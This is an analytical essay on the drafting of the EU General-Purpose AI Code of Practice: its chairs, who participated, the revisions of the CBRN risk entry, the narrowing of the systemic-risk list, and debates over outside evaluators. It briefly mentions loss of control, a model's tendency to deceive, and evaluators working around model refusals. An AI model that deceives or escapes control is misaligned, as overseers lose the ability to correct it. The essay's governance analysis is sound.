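CBRN risk was on the agenda before the AI Office had chosen the Code's drafters. On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the office opened a public consultation and invited people to take part in the drafting. The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2024) reproduced the questionnaire with its answers. In question 10, the office listed seven named systemic risks, "based on AI Act Recital 110 and international approaches", and asked whether the list was comprehensive. One was CBRN risk, and its description repeated the recital's wording on weapons, including a missing comma.

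The experts who later drafted the Code also had to decide what companies should do about CBRN risk, and knowledge of pathogens and chemical agents would matter most for that decision.

### How the drafting worked

Under the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024), participants would form a plenary that met online and split into four working groups. Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, group 2 with identifying and assessing systemic risks, group 3 with technical measures to reduce them, and group 4 with risk management inside companies. The AI Office would appoint independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. Neither they nor the participants were paid. Participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks, and the chairs would use the comments to write the next draft. Everyone was to look for common ground,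 but the call did not provide for a vote, so the chairs had to decide what to keep.

Under the call, the chairs of group 2 were to work out the list of risks "based on a proposal by the AI Office".

Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had applied to take part in the drafting by early September, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation in drafting* (2024). The Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September, and that the consultation had drawn almost 430 submissions by then. In a closing message to participants, the European AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings of the plenary and working groups, and over 1,600 responses to the three drafts.

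In each round, companies that develop general-purpose models could attend workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced the first workshop for 23 October, three weeks before the first draft. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) describes that draft as based on the consultation and the providers' workshop. So at that stage the companies had discussed the Code's content directly with the chairs, while other participants had mainly sent written answers.

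The first draft came out on 14 November. The working groups met from 18 to 21 November, comments closed at noon on 28 November, and the second draft followed on 19 December.

### The nine drafters of the safety rules

Four of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs worked on transparency and copyright. The other nine drafted what became the Safety and Security chapter, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) confirms. The table is based on the biographies the Commission published when it announced the appointments.

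| Group | Name and role | Field | Position in September 2024 | British link in the biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Matthias Samwald, chair | AI for science and medicine | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna | None |
| 2 | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Standards for advanced AI; algorithmic bias | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Post and doctoral research at Oxford |
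| 2 | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Systems design; tests of autonomous AI | Independent | Helped build research teams at the UK AI Safety Institute |
| 3 | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Deep learning | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila, an AI institute | None |
| 3 | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | AI policy | Executive director, KIRA Center, Berlin | None |
| 3 | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | AI research and policy | Doctoral candidate, University of Cambridge | Adviser to the UK science secretary; co-founded the AI Safety Institute |
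| 4 | Marietje Schaake, chair | Technology policy | Fellow, Stanford University; former member of the European Parliament | None |
| 4 | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Technical AI governance | Doctoral candidate, Stanford University | None |
| 4 | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | AI regulation; governance of computing power | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security | Secondment to the UK Cabinet Office |

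None of the nine biographies mentions work in biosecurity, chemical weapons control or public health defence. The biographies are only a few lines long and could have left something out. But the AI Office wrote them to show that the chairs were qualified, so it would have had little reason to omit experience with one of the risks the chairs were about to regulate.

Samwald's field was the closest to biosecurity. He worked at a medical university on using AI to speed up research, which would have given him some sense of how a badly designed restriction on biology might hinder research. But how someone makes a weapon and how a health service detects an attack are different subjects.

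Zacherl and Rajkumar had both worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's early tests covered chemical and biological knowledge, but Zacherl's biography credits him with helping to build its technical research team and its team for evaluating autonomous systems, and Rajkumar's with co-founding the institute.

Bengio and Privitera had a different kind of exposure, from summarising other people's research on the subject. Bengio chaired the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the British government had commissioned, and Privitera was its lead writer. The interim version of May 2024 had a section headed "Dual use science risks", about AI helping people to misuse biology and chemistry. Recital 110 does not use that expression, but the AI Office's questionnaire does, and it also separates malicious use from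 malfunctions, as the interim report had done. The AI Office seems to have arranged the recital's wording under the report's headings. If so, Bengio and Privitera had helped to shape the questionnaire's list before they were appointed as drafters.

Four of the nine had worked or studied at British institutions, two of them at the body with the most direct experience of testing models for governments. The biographies do not show that anyone represented a British position. The call required chairs to have no interests that could affect their independence, and to declare any interests connected with the Code.

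Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise. Weapons were not the main subject of the debate. When the Commission announced the names, it said it had looked for expertise and independence, as well as geographical diversity and gender balance.

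### Specialists among the participants

A biosecurity researcher could have joined the plenary fairly easily. Academics, independent experts and expert organisations did not need a presence in the EU. They had to show expertise in at least one working-group topic, and one of those topics, the assessment of systemic risks, was broad enough to include biosecurity. Other non-profit groups had to be present in the EU and represent people the Code would affect.

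The rules suited public agencies less well. The AI Office could invite public bodies as observers if they worked on the risks of general-purpose models, a condition that fits an AI safety institute better than a public health agency or a national CBRN defence unit. A health agency or defence unit could still have advised its own government, since member states followed the drafting through the AI Board, but such advice would leave little public record.

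The Commission released only part of the information needed to check who attended. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page links to a list of professional organisations. In its call, the Commission had said only that participants' names "might" be made public. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that one participant asked for a full list of individuals and did not get it. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards.

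The missing list of individuals matters for biosecurity because academics took part in their own names, not for their universities. A virologist could have attended every meeting of group 2 without her university appearing on any list of organisations.

What remains is what participants wrote about themselves, and the clearest statements come from organisations that work on AI policy:

- Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* describes contributions to all four working groups and written feedback on several drafts.
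- CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was a member of groups 1, 2 and 4.
- ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that the organisation actively contributed to the safety section through several consultations.

These groups could all comment on how a company should assess risk, but none specialises in biological or chemical weapons. The public record contains no similar first-hand statement from an arms-control institute, a public health body or a national CBRN agency.

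Pour Demain, a European think tank, is the nearest thing to a specialist presence. Jimmy Farrell, who works there on AI policy, commented on the Code's drafting for the Corporate Europe Observatory investigation, and Laurent Bächler led the think tank's biosecurity programme. Bächler signed a joint letter on the EU's internal security strategy with specialists from Denmark, Norway, Spain and elsewhere. In it, Acevedo-Rocha, Bächler and colleagues suggest that a new EU action plan on CBRN threats could build on the CBRN entry in the draft Code. The letter shows that European biosecurity specialists knew about the Code and approved of the entry, but not that they helped to draft it.

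### Expertise in written submissions

Specialists could also submit written evidence without attending a meeting, but the consultation form was poorly suited to technical advice. It limited each comment to 700 characters, roughly a hundred words, although respondents could add links and further material. Question 10 was only about whether the list of risks was complete, so a specialist who was content to see CBRN risk on it could tick "yes" without advising the chairs on how to test a model. Homo Digitalis used its comment to ask for fuller coverage of fundamental rights and did not discuss weapons.

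Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts from five fields, including CBRN risk. The experts judged whether 27 safety measures would reduce four of the risks in recital 110, including CBRN. Some of the measures could be used directly against biological risk, such as removing a model's knowledge of pathogen design or filtering out viral genome sequences.

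Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% of the experts agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing information on security threats would be. At least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible. The survey asked them to assume that the measures were legally required and well carried out, so the results may overstate how well the measures would work in practice. Only 7.9% of the sample came from industry.

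The study is dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft appeared, so the finished version came too late to inform that draft. One co-author, Rishi Bommasani, was a vice-chair of the transparency group, but the paper states that the work began before his role in the Code and was unrelated to it. The chairs could have used the results for later drafts, but many of the same ideas were already circulating, so a later measure that resembles one in the survey may not have come from it.

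The US AI Safety Institute took a more direct approach that autumn, asking specifically for information about the safety of chemical and biological AI models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has 25 years of experience in biosecurity, replied with its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), dated 3 December, five days after the EU's comment period closed. Specialists were evidently willing to write at length when a government asked about their own field. The EU could have sought similar input through workshops, which its call allowed for on topics that needed better understanding. The Commission's tentative timeline for December 2024 to May 2025 includes plenaries, working groups and provider workshops, but no session on CBRN risk.

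### Complaints about access

Groups concerned with copyright and fundamental rights complained most loudly about the process, but the obstacles they described would also have affected a small biosecurity organisation.

Corporate Europe Observatory reported that nearly 400 organisations won approval to take part, and that only model providers could attend the separate workshops. Fifteen American companies made up almost half of the reported invitation list. Other participants could not unmute themselves or use the chat in meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. A technical question about testing for toxin design would have had to compete for votes with questions about copyright, in an audience with far more authors and publishers than virologists.

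Participants also had little time. According to the investigation, they sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Many civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. The European Writers' Council complained to the Commission about a "rushed procedure", and its *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, one participant recalled, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

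A further complaint concerned the consultancies that supported the AI Office. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the firms had business ties to model providers. Insiders told the investigators that the consultants reviewed or summarised written input for the drafting. If so, a specialist's submission may have reached the chairs in condensed form. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

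The criticism continued into June 2025, when Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the Code neared completion.

On the workshops, the Commission answered that providers are the Code's main addressees and took part in the plenary like everyone else. It also promised minutes of the workshops to all participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received them, and the Commission had not replied to the investigators by the time they published. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Farrell thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

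The chairs largely conceded the point about time. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they wrote that more time for consultation would be needed, and according to the drafting plan there had been "insufficient time" for detailed proposals. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that they had concentrated on clarifying and adding detail because little time had passed since the first round of feedback. Some participants were still satisfied, including Partnership on AI, which found most of its recommendations in the final text and praised the use of feedback at each stage.

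Providers' privileged access could have given the chairs more biological expertise to draw on. OpenAI and Anthropic, both on the reported list for the workshops, had already tested their models for biological misuse with help from outside specialists. Their staff may have known more about such tests than almost anyone in the plenary. But they also worked for companies that the Code would bind, so they had an interest in rules that matched their employers' existing practices.

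### Whether missing expertise would show in the text

The first draft describes CBRN risk in a single sentence, as "dual-use science risks" that enable weapons attacks. The chairs kept the recital's list of steps towards a weapon but dropped the reference to lower barriers to entry, so the sentence covers help for a trained scientist as clearly as help for a novice. The draft does not explain this change. A biosecurity specialist might well have recommended it, but an editor might also have made it to shorten the sentence.

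Nobody needed a background in virology to adapt this inherited wording, so a lack of specialists would be very hard to detect there.

Biosecurity expertise would be easier to see in the rules on testing, where someone has to decide which steps towards a weapon are difficult, which of them a model could make easier, and what test result should worry a company. The first draft names suitable methods, including studies of human uplift and "proxy evaluations for classified materials", tests that stand in for questions too sensitive to ask directly. The drafters evidently knew how companies and government institutes were testing models. But the draft applies these methods to systemic risks in general and leaves the biology to evaluators "qualified for the relevant risk". It requires companies to sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, but asks participants what those tiers should be.

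The draft also gives loss of control one sentence, and a vaguer one, even though Bengio had written about that danger for years and Zacherl had worked on tests for autonomous systems. This suggests that the CBRN entry was not short because the chairs lacked specialist advice. They had little time and wanted rules that would not become outdated quickly. For those reasons, they would have written a brief, general CBRN entry even with a biosecurity specialist among them.

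Hopkins (2025) objected in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that specialised biological models escape regulation. This best-known biological gap in the rules does not establish what biosecurity expertise the chairs had, because the Act had confined the Code to general-purpose models before they began work.

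## November 2024 to July 2025: the risk list through three drafts and the final text

CBRN risk stayed on the Code's compulsory list through all three drafts and the final text, but the chairs rewrote the entry each time. It began as one sentence about weapons attacks and was expanded to cover accidents and the risk that AI could make weapons deadlier as well as make attacks easier. Meanwhile, the list shrank from six risks to four. Rights groups and open-source developers asked why companies should have to assess a still largely hypothetical danger when AI models were already discriminating against people.

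### Four versions of the CBRN entry

| Text | Harm | What a model might do | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | "Dual-use science risks" that enable "weapons attacks" | Not specified | "weapons development, design, acquisition, and use" |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | "weapons attacks" | "significantly lowering the barriers of entry for malicious actors" | "development, design, acquisition, and use of weapons" |
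| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | "attacks or accidents" | Lower barriers significantly, or "increasing the potential impact achieved" | "design, development, acquisition, and use of such weapons" |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | "attacks or accidents" | Lower barriers significantly, or "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved" | "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials" |

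In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs dropped the phrase about dual-use science and restored the mention of lower barriers to entry, which is in recital 110 but was missing from their first draft. They also added that the risk-list item was "without prejudice to legitimate scientific research".

*Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024), from the Brussels digital rights organisation CDT Europe, had raised that problem. It argued that it is not always obvious whether an analysis will lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and that broad definitions could lead companies to block legitimate science. CDT Europe preferred safeguards based on how users behave to those that screen what they write. The chairs' note addresses part of this concern, but the chairs did not say what prompted the note, and they had 354 responses to the first draft to draw on.

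The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made the biggest changes. It added "accidents" to the entry, which then covered a laboratory that accidentally lets a pathogen escape after following a model's bad advice. The chairs also removed the word "weapons" from the description of the attacks. The earlier wording might have missed a chemical attack carried out without making a chemical weapon, such as blowing up a chlorine tank at a factory.

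The third draft was also the first to mention greater impact as well as lower barriers. The phrase "malicious actors" applies only to the part about barriers, so the part about impact is not limited to a particular kind of user.

A smaller edit made the entry stricter. In the second draft, the risk included lower barriers "for example". The chairs deleted "for example" in the third draft, and its glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum a term requires. The final text keeps that definition. A signatory that tested only whether its model helps novices, and never considered experts, would therefore struggle to claim that it had covered the whole entry.

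The chairs gave almost no reasons for these changes. They summarized their changes after each part of the third draft, but in the summary for the risk list they said of the descriptions only that they had "refined and expanded" them. In the same summary, they explained that they had changed the label "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because stakeholders found the original clearer.

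Some of the July changes fixed problems in the third draft. The chairs had removed "weapons" from the first sentence of that draft but left "such weapons" in the next, where it no longer referred to anything. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) changed the phrase to "related weapons or materials", which also covers a toxic chemical or a radioactive source that nobody has yet built into a weapon. The chairs added release and distribution, the stages at which an attacker who already has a working agent must get it to the victims. They also raised the threshold for impact, which now has to increase "significantly".

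The note protecting research was already missing from the entry in the third draft. Its nearest equivalent in the final text is the recital about preserving beneficial biomedical capabilities.

In July the chairs gave the cyber offence entry nearly the same wording about barriers and impact as the CBRN entry. This suggests they were partly making the entries consistent, not only acting on advice about biology or chemistry. But the CBRN entry had already contained that wording for four months, and the drafts do not show who first proposed it.

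### From six risks to four

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
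| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | For potential consideration | Example to draw on |
| Privacy | Signatories may add it | Signatories must consider it | For potential consideration | Example to draw on |

Automated AI research, the use of models to speed up the development of further models, was the first item to lose its own entry in the risk list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a commentary by the company behind a large platform for sharing AI models, had objected that this was not a risk in itself, but at best a factor that could worsen other risks. A week later, in the second draft, the chairs moved automated research into the entry on human oversight. They wrote that they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves", but did not credit Hugging Face.

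In a box in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the whole list "might ultimately be better placed" in the office's own guidelines. It pointed out that "systemic risk" is a basic concept of the Act and has to mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. The list stayed in the Code. Moving it would have made CBRN risk part of the official reading of the law for all providers of the most capable models, but no company would have made a specific commitment to assess that risk.

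CDT Europe had wanted a broader entry than "large-scale, illegal discrimination". It argued that "large-scale" could make small minorities a lower priority, and that "illegal" would tie the assessment to anti-discrimination law whose application to AI was still unclear. The chairs kept both words in the second draft, then removed the risk from the compulsory list in the third draft in March.

They gave two reasons. First, they had "sharpened" the list to concentrate on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which is the first condition in the Act's definition. Second, some of the risks they had dropped were serious, but other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the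 largest digital companies.

Discrimination was vulnerable to the first reason because the chairs had described it in the second draft as a risk from "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies as opposed to its abilities. Once they insisted on capabilities, the entry was hard to keep. Loss of control depends partly on tendencies too, such as a tendency to deceive, but its description also refers to advanced abilities such as self-improvement.

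Manipulation stayed on the list in a narrower form. The first draft had included large-scale disinformation and misinformation. The third draft concentrated on distorting people's behaviour so that they make harmful decisions, and moved false content to the list of other risks that signatories might consider.

### The criteria

The chairs published their list before their criteria. In the first draft, they asked participants what should count when deciding whether a risk is systemic. In the second, they set out the considerations they said they had used to create the list. Readers could not check whether the chairs had derived the list from those considerations or fitted the considerations to the list afterwards.

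The Code's drafters had little established theory to work from. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) calls systemic risk in AI "undertheorized" and draws on finance, climate change and cybersecurity, because the concept already shapes regulation in those fields.

In the final text, the chairs divided the criteria into essential and contributing characteristics. The three essential ones repeat the Act's own conditions for a systemic risk, beginning with the link to high-impact capabilities. The six contributing characteristics are that:

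- the risk grows with a model's capabilities, or may emerge only at the frontier;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than people can respond;
- it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions;
- the damage is permanent or very hard to reverse;
- a small number of people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A deliberate epidemic meets nearly all of them. A contagious pathogen can spread before health authorities identify it, overwhelm hospitals and then disrupt much else. A small group could start an epidemic, and nobody can reverse the deaths. A chemical attack is a weaker match because it does not pass from person to person, but it is also fast, irreversible and possible with few attackers. Reach matters least for CBRN risk because a single user could be enough, although a model with more users is more likely to have a dangerous one.

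The second draft also had three practical criteria, and CBRN risk did well on those too. One was whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, and the chairs cited the G7 code among others. Another was whether a model's provider can assess the risk meaningfully. The last was "established practice", meaning that some providers, scientists or others had shown how to assess parts of the risk, as leading companies had for biological misuse.

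The chairs removed the practical criteria in March, saying these might change or depend on a signatory's circumstances. They did not reopen the question of whether CBRN risk belonged on the list.

None of the nine characteristics is about how likely the harm is, although probability matters when a signatory interprets unclear parts of the list or analyses a risk. A risk could qualify because it would be fast, irreversible and within reach of a few people, even if experts disagreed about whether it would ever happen. Leaving out probability helps the case for listing CBRN risk more than the case for listing discrimination, since discrimination is common, often gradual, and found in simple models as well as advanced ones.

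Specificity to high-impact capabilities is still the hardest condition for CBRN risk to meet, and critics doubted the evidence on that point.

### Discrimination and other present harms

CDT Europe's main complaint about the first draft was that the chairs had their priorities "backwards". It found no clear evidence that current or imminent models added significantly to CBRN or cyber risk compared with existing technology, and cited a research survey by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues and a US government report, both from 2024. It contrasted this lack of evidence with the large body of research on bias in general-purpose models.

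Part of CDT Europe's concern was that companies would work first on the risks the Code named, which might leave small companies and open-source projects with little money or staff for the others. It asked the chairs to add privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It also asked them either to put the least speculative risks first or to make clear that the order meant nothing. In the final text, CBRN risk moved up from second place to first and loss of control moved up to second, with no explanation of the order.

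The third draft brought stronger protests. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*. All eight signatories had helped negotiate the Act, Carme Artigas for the Spanish presidency and the others for the European Parliament. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

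Their legal argument was that the chairs had confused two steps. A model's capabilities or reach decide whether its provider falls in the upper tier. Once it does, in their view, the provider must assess every systemic risk the model poses, including risks to fundamental rights, whether or not the risk comes from advanced capabilities.

The wording of the Act supports the chairs on this point. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which limits the risks that count as well as the models covered. The negotiators quoted the later part of the definition, which mentions fundamental rights, but left out this condition. Their letter is good evidence of what they thought they had agreed in December 2023, but the law they adopted includes the condition.

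CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) tried to show that discrimination meets the condition. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones did, yet were more prejudiced against its speakers. If bias can grow as models advance, discrimination has something to do with capabilities. The finding poses a difficulty for the chairs' distinction but does not settle the matter, because a harm that is also common in weaker models may still not be "specific" to the strongest.

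CDT also cited recital 110 against the chairs, because the recital lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy alongside CBRN risk. To treat those risks differently from CBRN risk, the chairs had to rely on the definition and on the argument about other laws.

CDT answered the argument about other laws one by one:

- **The rest of the AI Act** mostly regulates AI systems. A product built on a powerful model may not count as high-risk, and even the maker of a high-risk product has to deal only with risks that it can reduce through its own design or instructions.
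- **The GDPR** applies to some AI models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.
- **The Digital Services Act** requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act** covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

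The short note in the third draft does not deal with these substantial gaps. CDT showed that the chairs were too optimistic in calling some of the harms they had dropped "better addressed" elsewhere. The laws the chairs cited at least contain rules on discrimination, privacy or illegal content, but they offer far less against a person who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent. A similar argument for dropping CBRN risk would therefore have been weaker.

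CDT Europe wanted a different order, clearer definitions and more risks on the list, and the negotiators named health, safety and fundamental rights as the foundations of the Act. Neither asked the chairs to remove CBRN risk. The conflict was over whether the risks should be treated equally, and over the limited time and money that companies would spend on them.

### Hugging Face and the evidence on biological risk

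Hugging Face went further and wanted CBRN risk taken off the compulsory list. In December 2024 it called contributions to such risks "a remote concern" and argued that the chairs were overlooking the most likely harm from these models, which would come from companies putting immature AI into essential services on a huge scale. It pointed to the worldwide computer outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 and warned that AI-written code could cause similar failures without any malicious user.

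It proposed three other categories: unsuitable use of AI in critical settings, threats to information security, and abuse that AI makes possible on a much larger scale. None mentioned chemical or biological weapons.

Hugging Face also suggested that the chairs had based their list on safety policies that several large developers had already published about these risks, which would make the list easy for those companies to accept. It argued that this would let a few firms define the dangers and measure them in ways that outsiders could not check.

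The second draft gave this theory some support a week later, when the chairs named established practice among their criteria and mentioned work by model providers first. But company policies cannot fully explain the CBRN entry, because governments had put the same risk into the G7 code and recital 110 before the chairs were appointed. Companies still played some part in the entry, since the G7 wording drew on their own 2023 commitments.

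By March 2025 Hugging Face accepted cyber offence as a risk that developers could measure and reduce, but not the other three. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) quoted a study of biological risk that found that "current LLMs and BTs do not pose an immediate risk" (LLMs are large language models, and BTs are specialised biological tools). It argued that no developer could prove it had been careful enough without a scientific consensus on how to test for the danger. It also argued that large companies could afford to produce results that looked relevant, while small and open developers, who depend on shared methods, could not. Hugging Face had an interest in making this argument because those developers use its platform, but that does not invalidate the point about cost.

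The quotation is a weaker argument against assessing CBRN risk than it looks. It describes the models of its time, and the same sentence ends with a call for more rigorous ways to understand how future models could increase biological risk. The Code requires companies to assess the risk, not to conclude that it is high. A company whose model gives an attacker no meaningful help can report that, provided it has assessed the risk properly.

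The chairs had expected this kind of uncertainty from the start. In the European Commission's first draft, they wrote that the Code should suit the models of 2025 and later, and that its measures should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm". The second draft added the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious danger before the science is complete. In both that draft and the final text, signatories are asked to consider the direction of research and adoption when they identify risks.

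The two sides disagreed mainly over whether companies should have to spend heavily on a danger before there was evidence of it. Hugging Face and CDT Europe wanted the evidence first. The chairs thought that a sufficiently terrible and irreversible harm justified starting the work earlier, since waiting for clear evidence could mean waiting for an attack. That reasoning could justify work on almost any frightening scenario, and the criteria only partly limit it.

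The chairs replied to concerns about the burden on small developers in a set of questions and answers published with the third draft. They expected the rules for systemic risk to cover only 5 to 15 companies, and intended a lighter process for newcomers with fewer resources. Hugging Face doubted the number, because small teams were increasingly reaching state-of-the-art performance by building on open models. By July the chairs themselves feared that the computing threshold would bring too many models under the rules.

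As a compromise, Hugging Face proposed moving CBRN risk, manipulation and loss of control to the optional list until the Code's next review. The chairs wanted a review every two years, so a developer could have released several generations of models in the meantime without any commitment under the Code to check whether they helped with biological weapons, although large companies could have continued their tests voluntarily. The chairs kept all three risks on the compulsory list.

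### The search for other risks

The chairs responded to the rights groups in the final text by changing what signatories must do about risks outside the compulsory list. They did not restore discrimination to that list.

The third draft listed those risks for "potential consideration", and the chairs wrote that providers "may choose" to assess them. CDT thought this would discourage companies from looking for them, because a company was to select such a risk for assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT noted that this would also affect outside assessors, who had to examine only the risks that the company itself had identified.

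The final wording is firmer and requires signatories to compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI also describes this as part of their commitment. The text gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the environment, as well as new ones such as public mental health and the concentration of power. The chairs also expanded the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk to include those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

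This only partly answers the charge that rights had become entirely voluntary. A company must now consider discrimination, but it can still decide that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and take it no further. It cannot do this with CBRN risk, because the Code already includes that risk for every signatory.

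## What European and British groups asked for on chemical and biological risk

European and British groups that worried about AI-assisted weapons had little need to campaign for CBRN risk to be listed, because the AI Office had put it on its proposed list in July 2024, before it chose the Code's chairs. Most of what these groups published over the following year was about the duties attached to the list, such as who should test a model and how much risk a company may accept. Participants commented on the drafts through the European Commission's online forms, so outsiders can check only the requests that a group chose to publish.

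### Outside evaluators

Several groups wanted people from outside the company to test a model before its release. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) made the fullest case for this on 20 March 2025, nine days after the third draft came out. Lisa Soder worked at Interface, the Berlin think tank formerly called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, and Amin Oueslati at The Future Society.

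Soder and Oueslati proposed requiring every provider under the Code's systemic-risk rules to commission an independent assessment of both its risk management and its model. A provider could skip this only if it had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. They included the exemption because few organisations could yet do the work. They expected a firm rule to give new assessors a reason to enter the market.

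They argued mainly that a company testing its own model has a conflict of interest, because it both designs the test and judges the results. Testers also have great freedom in choosing their methods, and in biology that choice can change the result. A tester who asks a model a few blunt questions about pathogens and records the refusals will get a reassuring result, while a virologist who knows how to work around refusals might get a very different one.

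Soder and Oueslati also pointed out that EU law already requires independent checks on medical devices and some machinery, and a yearly outside audit of the largest online platforms. Machinery is the weaker comparison, because a boiler inspector works to a settled standard, while nobody has agreed what result on a biology test makes a model too dangerous. The platform audits are a better precedent because they began when the businesses that carry them out were new, as AI auditors are now.

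Soder and Oueslati also argued on economic grounds that independent assessments would give small European firms information they cannot get for themselves. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small firm that builds on a large American model has to take the terms it is offered. To make these assessments work, Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and governments to fund the evaluators and expand public testing bodies. They did not single out CBRN risk, and their examples of the expertise required were cybersecurity, social science and disinformation.

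WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, went further and asked for outside assessment by default for all general-purpose models, not only the most capable. It objected that the third draft let companies avoid this by relying on their own expertise or by showing that a model was "similarly safe" to another one. CDT Europe and other rights groups had complained that CBRN risk was too prominent on the list, but rights and safety campaigners could agree on the use of outside evaluators.

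Gaia Marcus directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London organisation that researches the effects of AI on society. She regretted that the chairs had narrowed the range of risks in the third draft and apparently cut back protection for whistleblowers. She welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder for providers to excuse themselves from independent assessment. She also wanted to strengthen the requirement that companies share information with the regulator before release. Like Soder and Oueslati, she did not mention chemical or biological weapons.

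### What 76 experts thought would work

Much of the published evidence for outside evaluation came from the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for it. Risto Uuk, the institute's head of European policy and research, led the survey of 76 experts on measures against systemic risk. Three of the survey's six authors worked at the institute, and another worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation.

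The Future of Life Institute (2023) included third-party assessment in its recommendations for the negotiations on the Act. In April 2026, it commented on the Commission's draft evaluation rules in Uuk (2026), *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

Uuk and colleagues chose the 27 measures by searching academic papers, industry reports and policy documents, and partly by using their own judgement. They picked respondents who had influential publications, led professional bodies or had a role in major AI conferences. Respondents rated the measures, gave reasons and selected a preferred combination of up to ten.

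The table shows the share of respondents who strongly or somewhat agreed that each measure would effectively reduce CBRN risk, alongside the result for discrimination.

| Measure | CBRN risk | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 91% | 70% |
| Third-party audits before release | 87% | 79% |
| Risk assessments before release | 86% | 78% |
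| Filtering what goes into and comes out of a model | 84% | 66% |
| Outside review of a company's testing | 83% | 74% |
| Red lines, set by a third party, that halt work on a model | 78% | 54% |
| Restrictions on capabilities | 75% | 33% |
| Advanced information security | 66% | 36% |
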